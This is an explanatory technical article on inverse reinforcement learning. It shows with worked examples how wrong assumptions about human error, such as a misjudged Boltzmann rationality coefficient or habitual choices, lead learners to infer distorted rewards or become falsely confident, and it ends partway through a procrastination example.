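# How wrong assumptions about human error distort rewards inferred from behavior

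## Inferring rewards from imperfect behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes with numbers, and a program searches for behavior that earns a high score. But for many tasks, nobody can write down the reward function. A taxi driver, for example, can pick a good route across a city much more easily than she can state how many seconds a left turn is worth. IRL tries to infer her reward function from the route she picks. Engineers use IRL in robotics and self-driving cars. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google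 Maps trips.

People do not act perfectly on what they want, so every IRL method contains an assumption about how the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behavior the learner observes) makes mistakes. This assumption determines how much a surprising action should change the learner's estimate of the reward and how much the learner should attribute the action to error. If the assumption is wrong, both the inferred reward and the learner's confidence in it can be wrong.

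### States, actions and values

Researchers usually frame the problem using a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

Suppose a walker is at the edge of a small park with a café on the far side. The states are the squares of the park. The paved path bends around the green and crosses two paved squares before the café, while cutting across the lawn or the flower bed crosses only one square. The walker gets a reward of 10 on entering the café, −1.9 on entering the lawn, −2.9 on entering the flower bed and 0 on entering a paved square. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

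The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For the walker's first move:

- paved path: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1
- lawn: −1.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.1
- flower bed: −2.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 6.1

The best policy takes the path. Choosing the lawn loses 1 unit of value and choosing the flower bed loses 2.

### From behavior back to reward

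*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the IRL problem as inferring a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. In the park example, an observer knows the map and sees where the walker goes, but does not know how much the walker minds stepping on the grass.

Even flawless behavior doesn't fully determine the reward. Any lawn penalty above 0.9 makes the paved path the better choice, so a walker who always takes the path could have a penalty of 1 or of 100. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every action equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior would not identify a single reward.

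Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by asking for a probability distribution over rewards instead of one answer. Bayes' rule supplies it. If D stands for the observed behavior,

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The prior P(R) is the learner's belief about the reward R before seeing any behavior. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that a demonstrator with reward R would produce the observed behavior D, and the assumption about human error enters only here. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result to sum to 1 gives the posterior over rewards. The learner can then plan for the average reward under the posterior, which Ramachandran and Amir proved gives the policy with the smallest expected loss.

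### What one mistake does to a strict learner

The simplest likelihood gives probability zero to any action that is not the best one. Suppose the walker has the rewards above, takes the path on nine days, and on the tenth wanders over the lawn while looking at a phone. The tenth walk has probability zero under the true reward, so the posterior probability of the true reward is also zero, whatever the prior and however many more times the walker takes the path.

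If the lawn penalty is the only unknown, it must be exactly 0.9 to permit both kinds of walk, because path and lawn tie at that value. The strict learner therefore infers that the walker is indifferent between the two routes, even though the walker took one of them nine times out of ten.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a related failure in methods that look for a reward under which the demonstrated behavior scores clearly higher than every alternative. Often no such reward exists, because the behavior is imperfect or because the learner's model of the environment omits something the demonstrator could see.

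### The Boltzmann model

The usual remedy is to let mistakes happen but make costly ones rare. In the Boltzmann model the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. For the walker's first move the formula gives:

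| First move | Value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paved path | 8.1 | 33.3% | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Lawn | 7.1 | 33.3% | 24.5% | 0.67% |
| Flower bed | 6.1 | 33.3% | 9.0% | 0.005% |
| Average value lost | | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.007 |

At β = 0 the walker chooses at random. Each unit of lost value divides an option's probability by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the strict one again. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that, in this limit, the posterior probability of any reward that the observed choice does not maximize goes to zero.

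With a finite β, the observer can still identify the true reward after the walker slips. Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely rewards, the true one and one in which the walker does not mind the lawn at all (a penalty of 0). With β = 1, a single walk over the lawn lowers the probability of the true reward from 50% to about 26%. Nine walks on the path then raise the odds of the true reward to roughly 900 to 1.

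That calculation multiplies the probabilities of the ten walks, which is valid only if errors on different days are independent. Ramachandran and Amir obtained independence by assuming that the expert is not exploring and follows a fixed policy. Their simulated experts did not follow the Boltzmann model. One was a program that had not finished learning the task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method still recovered rewards better than Ng and Russell's algorithm, which is encouraging, but the comparison does not show how much the mismatch reduced accuracy.

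### Choosing a whole trajectory

Ziebart and colleagues applied the same exponential rule to complete routes. When each action has only one possible outcome, their model makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They include β in the reward weights instead of treating it as a separate parameter.

The trajectory model and the action-by-action model can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally rewarding routes between two points. Route 3 splits off at the start, while routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and divide later. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives each of the two equally good first moves 50%, then splits the shared stretch's 50% evenly between routes 1 and 2. It therefore predicts that people will take route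 3 twice as often as either of the others, only because of where the routes branch.

The gap comes from how each model values a junction. The action model uses the value of the best continuation. The trajectory model in effect uses (1/β) log Σ exp(β × value), summed over all the continuations, so a junction with two equally good exits is worth (log 2)/β more than a junction with one. That bonus raises the probability of taking the shared first stretch from one half to two thirds. When chance affects where actions lead, the uncorrected trajectory model describes a demonstrator who seeks risk, as Rawat and Rust explain. Ziebart and others published the correction in 2010.

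The trajectory and action models predicted real drivers' routes similarly well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested them on 7,403 trips held back from the fitting. The most likely route under the trajectory model overlapped with 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% under the action model, a statistically significant difference. The test measured only predicted routes, and the drivers' true rewards were unknown, so it cannot show which model recovered those rewards better.

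### Why this formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the Boltzmann model from the principle of maximum entropy in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose the learner knows only how far the demonstrator's choices fall short of the best on average. Many distributions of choices have that average. The principle is to choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, because it adds no further information. This means maximizing −Σ p log p while holding Σ p × value fixed and making the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p = β × value + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula, with β as the multiplier on the value constraint. Each average loss corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger loss means a smaller β. In the park example, an average loss of 0.42 corresponds to β = 1.

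This argument is about what to assume when one knows very little, and it is not evidence that people err this way. For example, a walker who takes the path 79% of the time, the flower bed 21% of the time and the lawn never also loses 0.42 on average, but the Boltzmann model with β = 1 describes that walker badly.

The other justification comes from economics, where the formula is called multinomial logit. Suppose that before each choice, a random error is added to the value of every option, and the demonstrator picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann model. With two options, the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution, so the chance of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × the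 gap in value)). The standard deviation of each error is about 1.28/β, so a larger β means smaller errors. At β = 1, the standard deviation exceeds the gap in value between path and lawn.

Economists and IRL researchers interpret these errors differently. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' random term as something the person cares about but the observer cannot see, so the person is choosing perfectly. In Bayesian IRL, the same term represents a failure to optimize. Both interpretations can give identical probabilities, so it may be impossible to tell from behavior alone whether the walk over the lawn was a mistake or a sensible response to a puddle on the path. Rawat and Rust also call both the Gumbel shape and the independence of the errors restrictive, and say these assumptions are popular largely because they make computation easier. Normally distributed errors are an equally natural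 choice but yield no simple formula.

### Only β times the reward shows in behavior

Multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies every action value by the same constant. In the Boltzmann formula, β and Q appear only as a product, so they cannot be inferred separately from behavior. A walker with β = 1 and the rewards above behaves the same as a walker with β = 5 and rewards one fifth as large: 2 for the café, −0.38 for the lawn and −0.58 for the flower bed. The same holds when people compare two options. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which covers rewards learned from people's comparisons of AI models' outputs, treats the probability of preferring one output as a logistic function of β times the difference in reward.

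A wrong β is therefore sometimes harmless. If the learner assumes a value, β̂, that is twice the true β and leaves the scale of the reward completely free, the inferred reward is half its true size and the best policy is unchanged. The value of β̂ matters once something else fixes the scale, such as a prior that favors rewards of a certain size or a fixed list of candidate rewards. Most practical methods do fix the scale. Jeon and colleagues, for instance, restrict the reward weights in their experiments to vectors of length 1.

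### Wrong noise level and wrong noise form

The parameter β̂ sets the noise level, which is how much random error the learner allows for. A man at a crowded lunch counter might glance at the board and pick a tuna sandwich in two seconds. A colleague who thinks he weighed the whole menu will take his choice as good evidence that he likes tuna best. She correctly assumes that near misses are more common than terrible choices and that his errors on different days are unrelated. Her only mistake is to underestimate how large his errors are, and a lower β̂ would correct it.

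The noise form specifies how fast the probability of errors falls as the reward they lose grows, and whether errors are independent. Consider a woman who drives to work by an old road every morning, although a new one would save her ten minutes, because she has never thought to change. A learner with the Boltzmann model treats twenty mornings as twenty separate decisions. Twenty independent errors in the same direction would be very unlikely, so the learner infers that she likes the old road. Lowering β̂ weakens the evidence from each morning, but no value of β̂ can make the model describe her correctly. She takes the worse road every day, while the model, under her true reward, never gives it more than a 50% chance.

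Habits are one reason the assumed form of human error can be wrong. Lapses are another. In a lapse, a person chooses without regard to the options' values, as when someone presses the wrong button in a lift and is as likely to pick a disastrous floor as an inconvenient one. Learning is a third reason, since a newcomer's errors shrink as she gets to know the town. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model does not describe learning, and adds a separate assumption that the newcomer's estimates approach the truth over time.

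### Where the model came from, and how researchers set β

The choice rule is older than IRL. Machine-learning papers commonly credit it to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the random-error version for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to decisions made over time in 1987. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir first used such a likelihood in IRL in 2007. The maximum-entropy version for trajectories followed in 2008.

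Ramachandran and Amir described β as the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They acknowledged in a footnote that a full treatment would include β in the inference, but they fixed its value for simplicity. Most later work did the same. Ghosal and colleagues found that researchers often omit β, which amounts to setting it to 1, or choose a constant by rule of thumb.

Recent papers continue this practice. The model in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) lets demonstrators have different rewards and puts a prior on the reward weights but not on β. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) write that most current Bayesian IRL methods need the designer to specify β. They leave estimating it to future work, and in their main experiments they gave their method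 the same β that had generated the demonstrations, a value that is not available when the demonstrators are people.

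## What a wrong noise level does to the inference

A learner with a wrong β̂ can infer a usable reward or become nearly certain of a false one, even from the same choices. The outcome depends mainly on whether the learner can change the overall size of the reward. A demonstrator with only two options can show both cases.

### Ten choices between two lunches

Suppose a woman prefers lunch A to lunch B by 1 unit of reward and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1. She picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73.1%. Over ten days she picks A seven times and B three times, about as expected. A learner starts with even odds on two explanations, that she prefers A by 1 and that she is indifferent.

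If she is indifferent, every choice has probability 1/2. If she prefers A by 1, the learner expects A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β̂). The ten choices therefore multiply the odds in favor of the preference by

(2 / (1 + e^−β̂))^7 × (2 / (1 + e^β̂))^3.

With the correct β̂ of 1, the data favor a preference for A over indifference by about 2.2 to 1. With β̂ = 3, the same data favor indifference by about 13 to 1, because each pick of A multiplies the odds of a preference by only 1.9, while each pick of B divides them by 10.5.

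More data make this worse. The last column below gives the average evidence from each further choice, in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and positive numbers favor the true explanation.

| β̂ | Predicted share of A if she prefers A by 1 | Odds after 7 picks in 10 | Average evidence per further choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 58.3% | 1.7 to 1 for the preference | +0.06 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.2 to 1 for the preference | +0.11 |
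| 1.8 | 85.8% | even | +0.06 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 13 to 1 for indifference | −0.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,400 to 1 for indifference | −0.66 |

At β̂ = 3, a hundred further choices typically add 16 nats of evidence for the wrong answer, or odds of about 11 million to 1. In the long run, the learner settles on whichever explanation better predicts her actual rate of choosing A, 73.1%. Neither fits well, but picking B on three days in ten would be very rare for someone who picks A 95.3% of the time and common for someone who tosses a coin. On average, the evidence favors the wrong answer only when β̂ is above about 2.2, so in this example the learner can overestimate β by a factor of two and still reach the truth, though more slowly.

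### Letting the strength of the preference vary

The learner above could not consider a weaker preference for A. Suppose that it can, and that the strength d may be any number. It then chooses the d for which 1 / (1 + exp(−β̂d)) matches how often she picks A. With β̂ = 3 and seven picks in ten, the best fit is d = log(7/3) / 3, or about 0.28. With more days of data, the estimate approaches 1/3. At that value β̂d is 1, so the learner correctly predicts how often she picks A and can order the lunch she prefers. Its only error is that it estimates her preference at a third of its true strength.

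The same trade-off appears in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses simulated judges to compare two courses of action. Halving β can lower the judges' share of correct labels from 90% to 75%, and halving the difference in reward between the two courses would have the same effect.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove a version of this for a robot that takes orders from an imperfect person. The robot infers the person's reward weights from the orders and does whatever is best under its estimate. If it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate (the weights that make the observed orders most probable), a wrong β̂ multiplies all the weights by β/β̂ and leaves every action unchanged. They suggest that this may be why maximum entropy IRL, which in effect sets β̂ to 1, works well in practice. Skalse and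 Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for sequential tasks. With unlimited data and a reward free to change scale, a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β̂ still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where it observed the demonstrator. They also prove that no other error in the behavioral model is harmless in this sense.

The argument holds only if there is enough data to include some mistakes. The woman has a 4% chance of picking A on all ten days. If she does, no finite d fits best, because every increase in d makes ten picks out of ten more probable. Milli and colleagues have this problem after a single order, so they cap the size of the weights. The cap makes the estimate finite, but it also limits how much the learner can rescale the weights.

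### When something else fixes the scale

Milli and colleagues also considered a robot that plans with the posterior mean of the weights, which would be the best strategy if β̂ were right. A wrong β̂ changes this robot's actions, because β̂ determines how much each choice counts relative to the prior.

Suppose the learner's two candidates are now "prefers A by 1" and "prefers B by 1", with starting odds of 20 to 1 for the second. Each pick of A multiplies the odds for the first candidate by e^β̂, and each pick of B divides them by e^β̂, so seven picks of A and three of B multiply them by e^(4β̂). At β̂ = 1 that factor is 55, and the final odds are 2.7 to 1 for A. At β̂ = 1/3 it is only 3.8, and the odds still favor B by 5.3 to 1. Too high a β̂ causes the opposite error. If the learner had good reason to start at 1,000 to 1 for B, the correct β̂ of 1 would leave the odds at 18 to 1 for B, while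 β̂ = 3 would move them to 163 to 1 for A. More choices eventually correct all of these errors, because at any β̂ above zero the odds move, on average, toward the lunch she really prefers.

More data do not correct the error from a wrong temperature when a constraint on the reward sets its scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) studies rewards built from several weighted criteria and requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Under that constraint, if the comparisons vary enough to separate the criteria, choices determine both the weights and the temperature. The paper estimates the temperature, but a learner that fixes it at a wrong value has to distort the weights.

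For example, suppose a commuter with β = 1 puts a weight of 0.75 on saving ten minutes and 0.25 on avoiding a change of trains. Half of his choices are between journeys that differ only by ten minutes, and he takes the faster one 67.9% of the time. The other half are between journeys that differ only by one change, and he avoids the change 56.2% of the time. With unlimited data, a maximum-likelihood learner whose weights must sum to 1 infers the following:

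| β̂ | Weight on ten minutes | Weight on one change |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

At β̂ = 3, shrinking both weights to a third of their size would fit his choices best, but the learner cannot do that, and the best compromise makes them too equal. It would then refuse two extra changes to save him ten minutes, a trade he would like. At β̂ = 1/3, tripling both weights would fit best, which is also impossible. Even with a weight of 1 on time, the learner predicts that he takes the faster train only 58% of the time, so it puts all the weight on time and concludes that changes do not bother him. It would then accept four extra changes to save ten minutes, which he would hate.

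Outside evidence can also fix the scale. In the lunch example, if the learner knows that serving A instead of B carries a penalty of 0.5 on the woman's true scale and uses β̂ = 3, it values A at only 1/3 more than B, so it serves B and gives up a net gain of 0.5. With β̂ = 1/3, it would infer a preference of 3 and accept a penalty of 2 for something worth 1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which estimates rewards and temperature jointly for competing players, describes a wrong temperature as systematically biasing the scale of the rewards.

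Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) analyze both the harmless and the harmful case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main results assume a known β, but they drop this assumption in an appendix. They write that a demonstrator with a different noise level "simply amounts to a rescaled reward", provided that the length of the rescaled weight vector stays within a fixed limit. The scaling factor is again β/β̂. Overestimating β shrinks the reward, which then always fits within the limit, while underestimating β stretches the reward and may push it past the limit.

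Even within the limit, Villin and colleagues (2026) find a loss that more demonstrations do not remove, with an upper bound proportional to (β/β̂ − 1)². This is consistent with Milli and colleagues' result because the two learners use their rewards differently. Milli's robot takes the action it estimates is best, so the scale of its estimate doesn't matter. Villin's learner acts through a Boltzmann-like policy, which multiplies the inferred reward by the assumed β̂. Since the inferred reward is β/β̂ times the true reward, the product is β times the true reward. The learner therefore reproduces the demonstrator's noise level and any loss that noise causes.

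The guarantee covers only small mismatches. In the appendix, the allowed difference between the true and rescaled weights shrinks as β̂ grows and is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the demonstration length. With the β̂ of 20 and 100-step demonstrations used in the paper's experiments, the guarantee would cover a relative error in β of about five parts in a million for a reward whose identifiable part has length 1. The rescaling is exact for an error of any size, provided the rescaled weights stay within the limit on their length, but the bound on the resulting loss is of little practical use at those settings.

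### One β̂ for choices of unequal difficulty

Rescaling also fails when the true β differs from one choice to the next. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers people who compare AI models' answers and notice some differences more easily than others. Two answers may get nearly equal votes because they are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that few people notice. A learner with a single β̂ infers a small difference in reward in both cases.

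In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to see. In one version of the example, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority is right about every pair. Yet if the learner sees each pair equally often and sets β̂ to 1, the best fit gives C a value of 0, A about 0.98 and B about 1.11, which ranks B first. Changing β̂ multiplies all three values by the same number, so it cannot correct the order.

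This happens because a single β̂ requires the log odds of A over C to equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Here the sum is 2.4, but the actual log odds of A over C are 0.4. The learner fits a compromise that lowers A's value and raises B's. Xing proves that a single reward can reproduce the votes exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every such loop. Checking these sums can detect the problem but cannot recover the true values, because if each pair may have its own β, any values that agree with the majorities can explain the same votes.

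### Three propositions about overestimating β

All the errors so far can occur in both directions, but many researchers consider a β̂ that is too high more dangerous than one that is too low. The best-known argument for this comes from Ghosal and colleagues, who advise that, without an accurate estimate, "one should err on the side of underestimation". They saw this asymmetry in simulations and offered three propositions, each about a single observed choice, as intuition for it. As written, none of the three holds in general, although the proof of the third establishes a weaker claim. The version in the AAAI conference proceedings contains the same statements and proofs.

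**A flawless demonstrator.** The proof of the first proposition has two errors. The proposition is that if the demonstrator never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate at every β̂, which would mean that a low β̂ does no harm when people are reliable. The proof assumes that the chosen option is the best one under the true reward and concludes that the true reward maximizes exp(β̂ × the value of the chosen option) among all rewards, which does not follow. It then treats this expression as the likelihood, leaving out the denominator, which is the sum over all the options.

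The two lunches provide a counterexample. Let the true preference for A be 1, let the rival candidate be a preference of 3, and let a flawless demonstrator pick A. At β̂ = 1, this choice has a probability of 73% under the true reward and 95% under the rival, so the true reward is not the maximum-likelihood estimate. The claim still fails if the reward weights are restricted to length 1, as they are in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. If A has only the first feature and B has only the second, true weights of (0.8, 0.6) imply a preference for A of 0.2, while weights of (1, 0) imply a preference of 1 and make the choice of A more probable.

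**Confidence.** According to the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases, meaning that the entropy of its posterior falls. The proof covers the two extremes. At β̂ = 0 the posterior equals the prior, and as β̂ grows without limit, only rewards under which the choice was best remain. With a uniform prior, the learner is at least as confident at the second extreme as at the first, but the proof does not cover the values in between.

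Suppose the same two candidates, preferences of 1 and 3, have equal prior probability and the demonstrator picks A once. At β̂ = 0 the posterior is even. As β̂ rises, the posterior tilts toward the stronger preference, reaching a split of 43% to 57% at β̂ = log 2, about 0.69. It then returns toward even, because at a very high β̂ both candidates predict A with near certainty. The tilt also reverses with the more realistic data of the ten lunches. As β̂ rises from 0, the learner first leans toward the preference, returns to even odds at about 1.8, and then becomes increasingly certain of indifference.

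**Mistakes.** The third proposition states that when a demonstrator picks an option that is worse than the best by Δ, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β̂ increases. The proof correctly shows that this likelihood is at most exp(−β̂Δ), but the likelihood can rise while that bound falls. Suppose four dishes are worth 10, 9, 0 and 0, and someone orders the second. Under the true reward, the probability of this choice is 25% at β̂ = 0 and 37% at β̂ = 0.5. It approaches zero only at higher values of β̂.

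The posterior also depends on how well the other candidates explain the mistake. Suppose the woman picks B once, and the candidates are again a true preference for A of 1 and a rival of 3. B is a mistake under both, but a bigger one under the rival. The odds in favor of the truth are 5.7 to 1 at β̂ = 1 and 384 to 1 at β̂ = 3, so a β̂ that is too high makes the learner more confident in the right answer here. A mistake counts against the true reward only when it would be a smaller mistake, or none, under some other candidate, as it was under indifference in the original example. For the same reason, the limiting result in the second proof requires at least one candidate under which the choice was best.

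### What remains of the advice to guess low

A sounder argument for the asymmetry is that a wrong β̂ makes the true reward predict choices less well, and a rival reward's average advantage over the true one can't exceed that loss. For the woman with β = 1 and a preference of 1, the loss is 0.05 nats per choice when β̂ is three times too low and 0.27 when it is three times too high. The loss from a low β̂ can never exceed 0.11 nats, because at worst the true reward gives the two options equal probability, but the loss from a high β̂ has no limit. At high values, each additional unit of β̂ adds about 0.27 nats. False certainty can therefore build up much faster when β̂ is too high.

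A low β̂ also limits how much any one choice can shift the inference. With two options, a single choice changes the log odds between two candidate reward functions by at most β̂ times the difference between the preferences they imply. This bound correctly replaces the second proposition, which confused a limit on confidence with confidence itself.

A wrong noise level distorts the learner's confidence even after one choice. If the candidates are "prefers A by 1" and "prefers B by 1", the learner infers that the woman prefers the lunch she picked, and is right 73% of the time. It assigns that inference a probability of 95% at β̂ = 3, but only 58% at β̂ = 1/3. If acting on a wrong belief is dangerous and waiting does little harm, underconfidence is clearly the better error.

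But in the original example, a learner with β̂ = 1/3 needs about 1.8 times as many choices as one with the correct value to reach the same certainty. Until it has seen them, it stays closer to its prior, which is safe only if the prior is reasonable.

A low β̂ can also lead to a confident error. If the candidates are preferences of 1 and 3 and the learner assumes β̂ = 1/3, the false preference of 3 matches the woman's choice probabilities exactly. Each choice then adds about 0.05 nats for the wrong answer, so after a hundred choices the odds in its favor are more than 100 to 1. The error grows more slowly than at β̂ = 3 but is just as permanent. The learner still serves her the right lunch, and the exaggeration does harm only when the learner has to weigh lunch against something else.

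Ghosal and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own simulations. Setting β̂ too low increased the squared error of the inferred reward but not the regret. They explain that adding a constant to a reward can change its values a lot while leaving behavior unchanged. Averaging may also contribute, because their candidate rewards all have length 1, and the mean of widely scattered candidates is a shorter vector that can still point in the right direction.

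In other cases the learner gets the ranking wrong, even when the demonstrator makes no errors. Suppose a man prefers A to B by 1 and C to D by 1, and always picks A and C. The learner considers only one alternative to these true preferences, in which he prefers A to B by 5 and D to C by 1. At β̂ = 1 the learner strongly favors the true preferences. At β̂ = 0.1 it expects so many errors that his consistent choice of C is only weak evidence against the alternative, and the alternative's larger preference for A better explains why he always picks A over B. After a hundred choices between A and B and a hundred between C and D, the learner favors the alternative by more than 1,000 to 1 and would give him D instead of C. The same can happen among rewards of equal length if some comparisons are much more frequent than others.

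## Why systematic errors lead to confident wrong answers

Most of the demonstrators in the previous section followed the Boltzmann model, and the learner only misjudged how noisy they were. The woman who drives the slower old road to work out of habit does not follow that model at any noise level. Suppose the new road is better for her by 1 unit of reward and the learner assumes β̂ = 1. Each morning she takes the old road, the learner becomes more confident that she prefers it, and after a year it is practically certain of this false preference.

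### The reward with the closest predictions

When no candidate reward describes the demonstrator, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among the candidates. In the long run, nearly all of it goes to the candidate whose predictions are closest to the actual behavior. The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the demonstrator chooses option a with probability p(a) and a candidate predicts q(a), the divergence is

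D(p‖q) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)).

The divergence is zero if the predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. The difference between two candidates' divergences is the average evidence, in nats per choice, for the candidate with the smaller divergence.

The driver takes the old road with probability 1, so a candidate's divergence is just −log of the probability it gives to the old road:

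| Candidate | Predicted share of old road | Divergence (nats per morning) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the new road by 1 (true) | 26.9% | 1.31 |
| Indifferent | 50% | 0.69 |
| Prefers the old road by 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 |

The true reward makes the worst predictions of the three. If the learner also considered a preference of 5 for the old road, that candidate would come even closer, at 0.007.

The statistical theory behind this goes back to Berk (1966), whose *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of candidates he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence even in models with infinitely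 many parameters. This may reassure a forecaster, who wants good predictions. But IRL uses predictions only to find the reward, and the theorems do not guarantee that the closest candidate has the right reward.

Berk also showed that the carrier can contain several candidates and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. In the previous section's example of the ten lunches, a preference for A and indifference predict the woman's choices equally well on average when β̂ is about 2.2. Each choice of A adds about 0.6 nats to the log odds of the preference and each choice of B subtracts about 1.6, so the log odds wander without any trend. Which explanation is ahead after a hundred choices depends on chance, but the log odds are typically 9.7 nats from even by then, which means odds of about 16,000 to 1.

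### Counting one decision ten times

The driver's case also shows how quickly false certainty grows. Suppose the learner compares only two candidates, the true "prefers the new road by 1" and the false "prefers the old road by 1", and starts with even odds. One morning on the old road has probability 73.1% under the false candidate and 26.9% under the true one, a ratio of e, or about 2.7 to 1. If the learner treats ten such mornings as independent decisions, it multiplies the ten ratios and gets e^10, or about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer.

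But the driver may have chosen her road only once, years ago, and repeated that choice. In that case, the ten mornings count as evidence of only one decision, and the correct odds are 2.7 to 1. They still favor the wrong answer, because she did choose the worse road, but a learner with those odds would remain open to correction.

Most habits fall in between. Suppose that after the first morning the driver reconsiders with probability r each day, choosing afresh by the Boltzmann model, and otherwise repeats the previous day's choice. If she chooses the old road with probability p when she decides, she takes it on all ten mornings with probability p × (1 − r + rp)^9. The odds in favor of the false candidate are then 4.2 to 1 if r = 0.1 and 44 to 1 if r = 0.5. The learner's error therefore depends on how often she decides, and the Boltzmann model assumes she decides every morning. Models with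 correlated errors, such as the Boltzmann policy distribution, drop that assumption.

### Too much confidence in the right reward

Repetition can distort the learner's confidence even when the closest reward is the true one. With a correct model and plenty of data, a 95% credible interval (a range that has 95% posterior probability) contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this can fail when the model is wrong. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centered on the maximum-likelihood estimate, but its width can be wrong.

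For a single parameter, the posterior variance after n observations is about 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum and measures how informative one observation is under the model. The estimate actually varies between samples with variance S/(nV²), where S is the true variance of the score, the slope of one observation's log-likelihood. If the model is correct, S equals V and the two variances agree. If it is wrong, they can differ, and the posterior does not correct for the difference. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, a learner estimates a mean and assumes that the measurements have a variance of 1. If their true standard deviation is 3, the 95% interval contains the mean only 49% of the time. If it is 1/3, the interval is three times too wide and nearly always contains the mean.

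Suppose the woman from the lunch example does choose by the Boltzmann model with β = 1, but only once a fortnight, and orders the same lunch for all ten working days. Over many fortnights she has A on 73.1% of days, so a learner with β̂ = 1 correctly infers a preference of 1. But the learner treats each of her decisions as ten separate ones, which makes its credible interval too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A nominal 95% interval then contains her true preference only 46% of the time. If she instead rotated her lunches on a fixed schedule, her choices would vary less than the model predicts, and the learner would be underconfident.

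Her habit makes the learner ten times slower but doesn't change what it eventually concludes. The driver never reconsiders, so the learner won't infer her true preference no matter how many mornings it observes.

### Alice and the nine days

A natural response is to let the learner estimate the noise level along with the reward. Steinhardt and Evans tried this in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, with a procrastinator called Alice. She has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she either works or waits. If she works, she incurs an effort penalty of 1 and later receives a reward R, minus a small penalty for each day of delay. The learner knows both penalties and infers R and the noise parameter β together.

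The Alice in the example works on the last possible day, whereas a perfectly rational Alice would work on the first day if the reward justified it and otherwise never. After she has waited six days, the learner assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean she does not care enough about the task to do it. When she then finishes it on the ninth day, the estimate of R jumps back to about where it was before the first observation.

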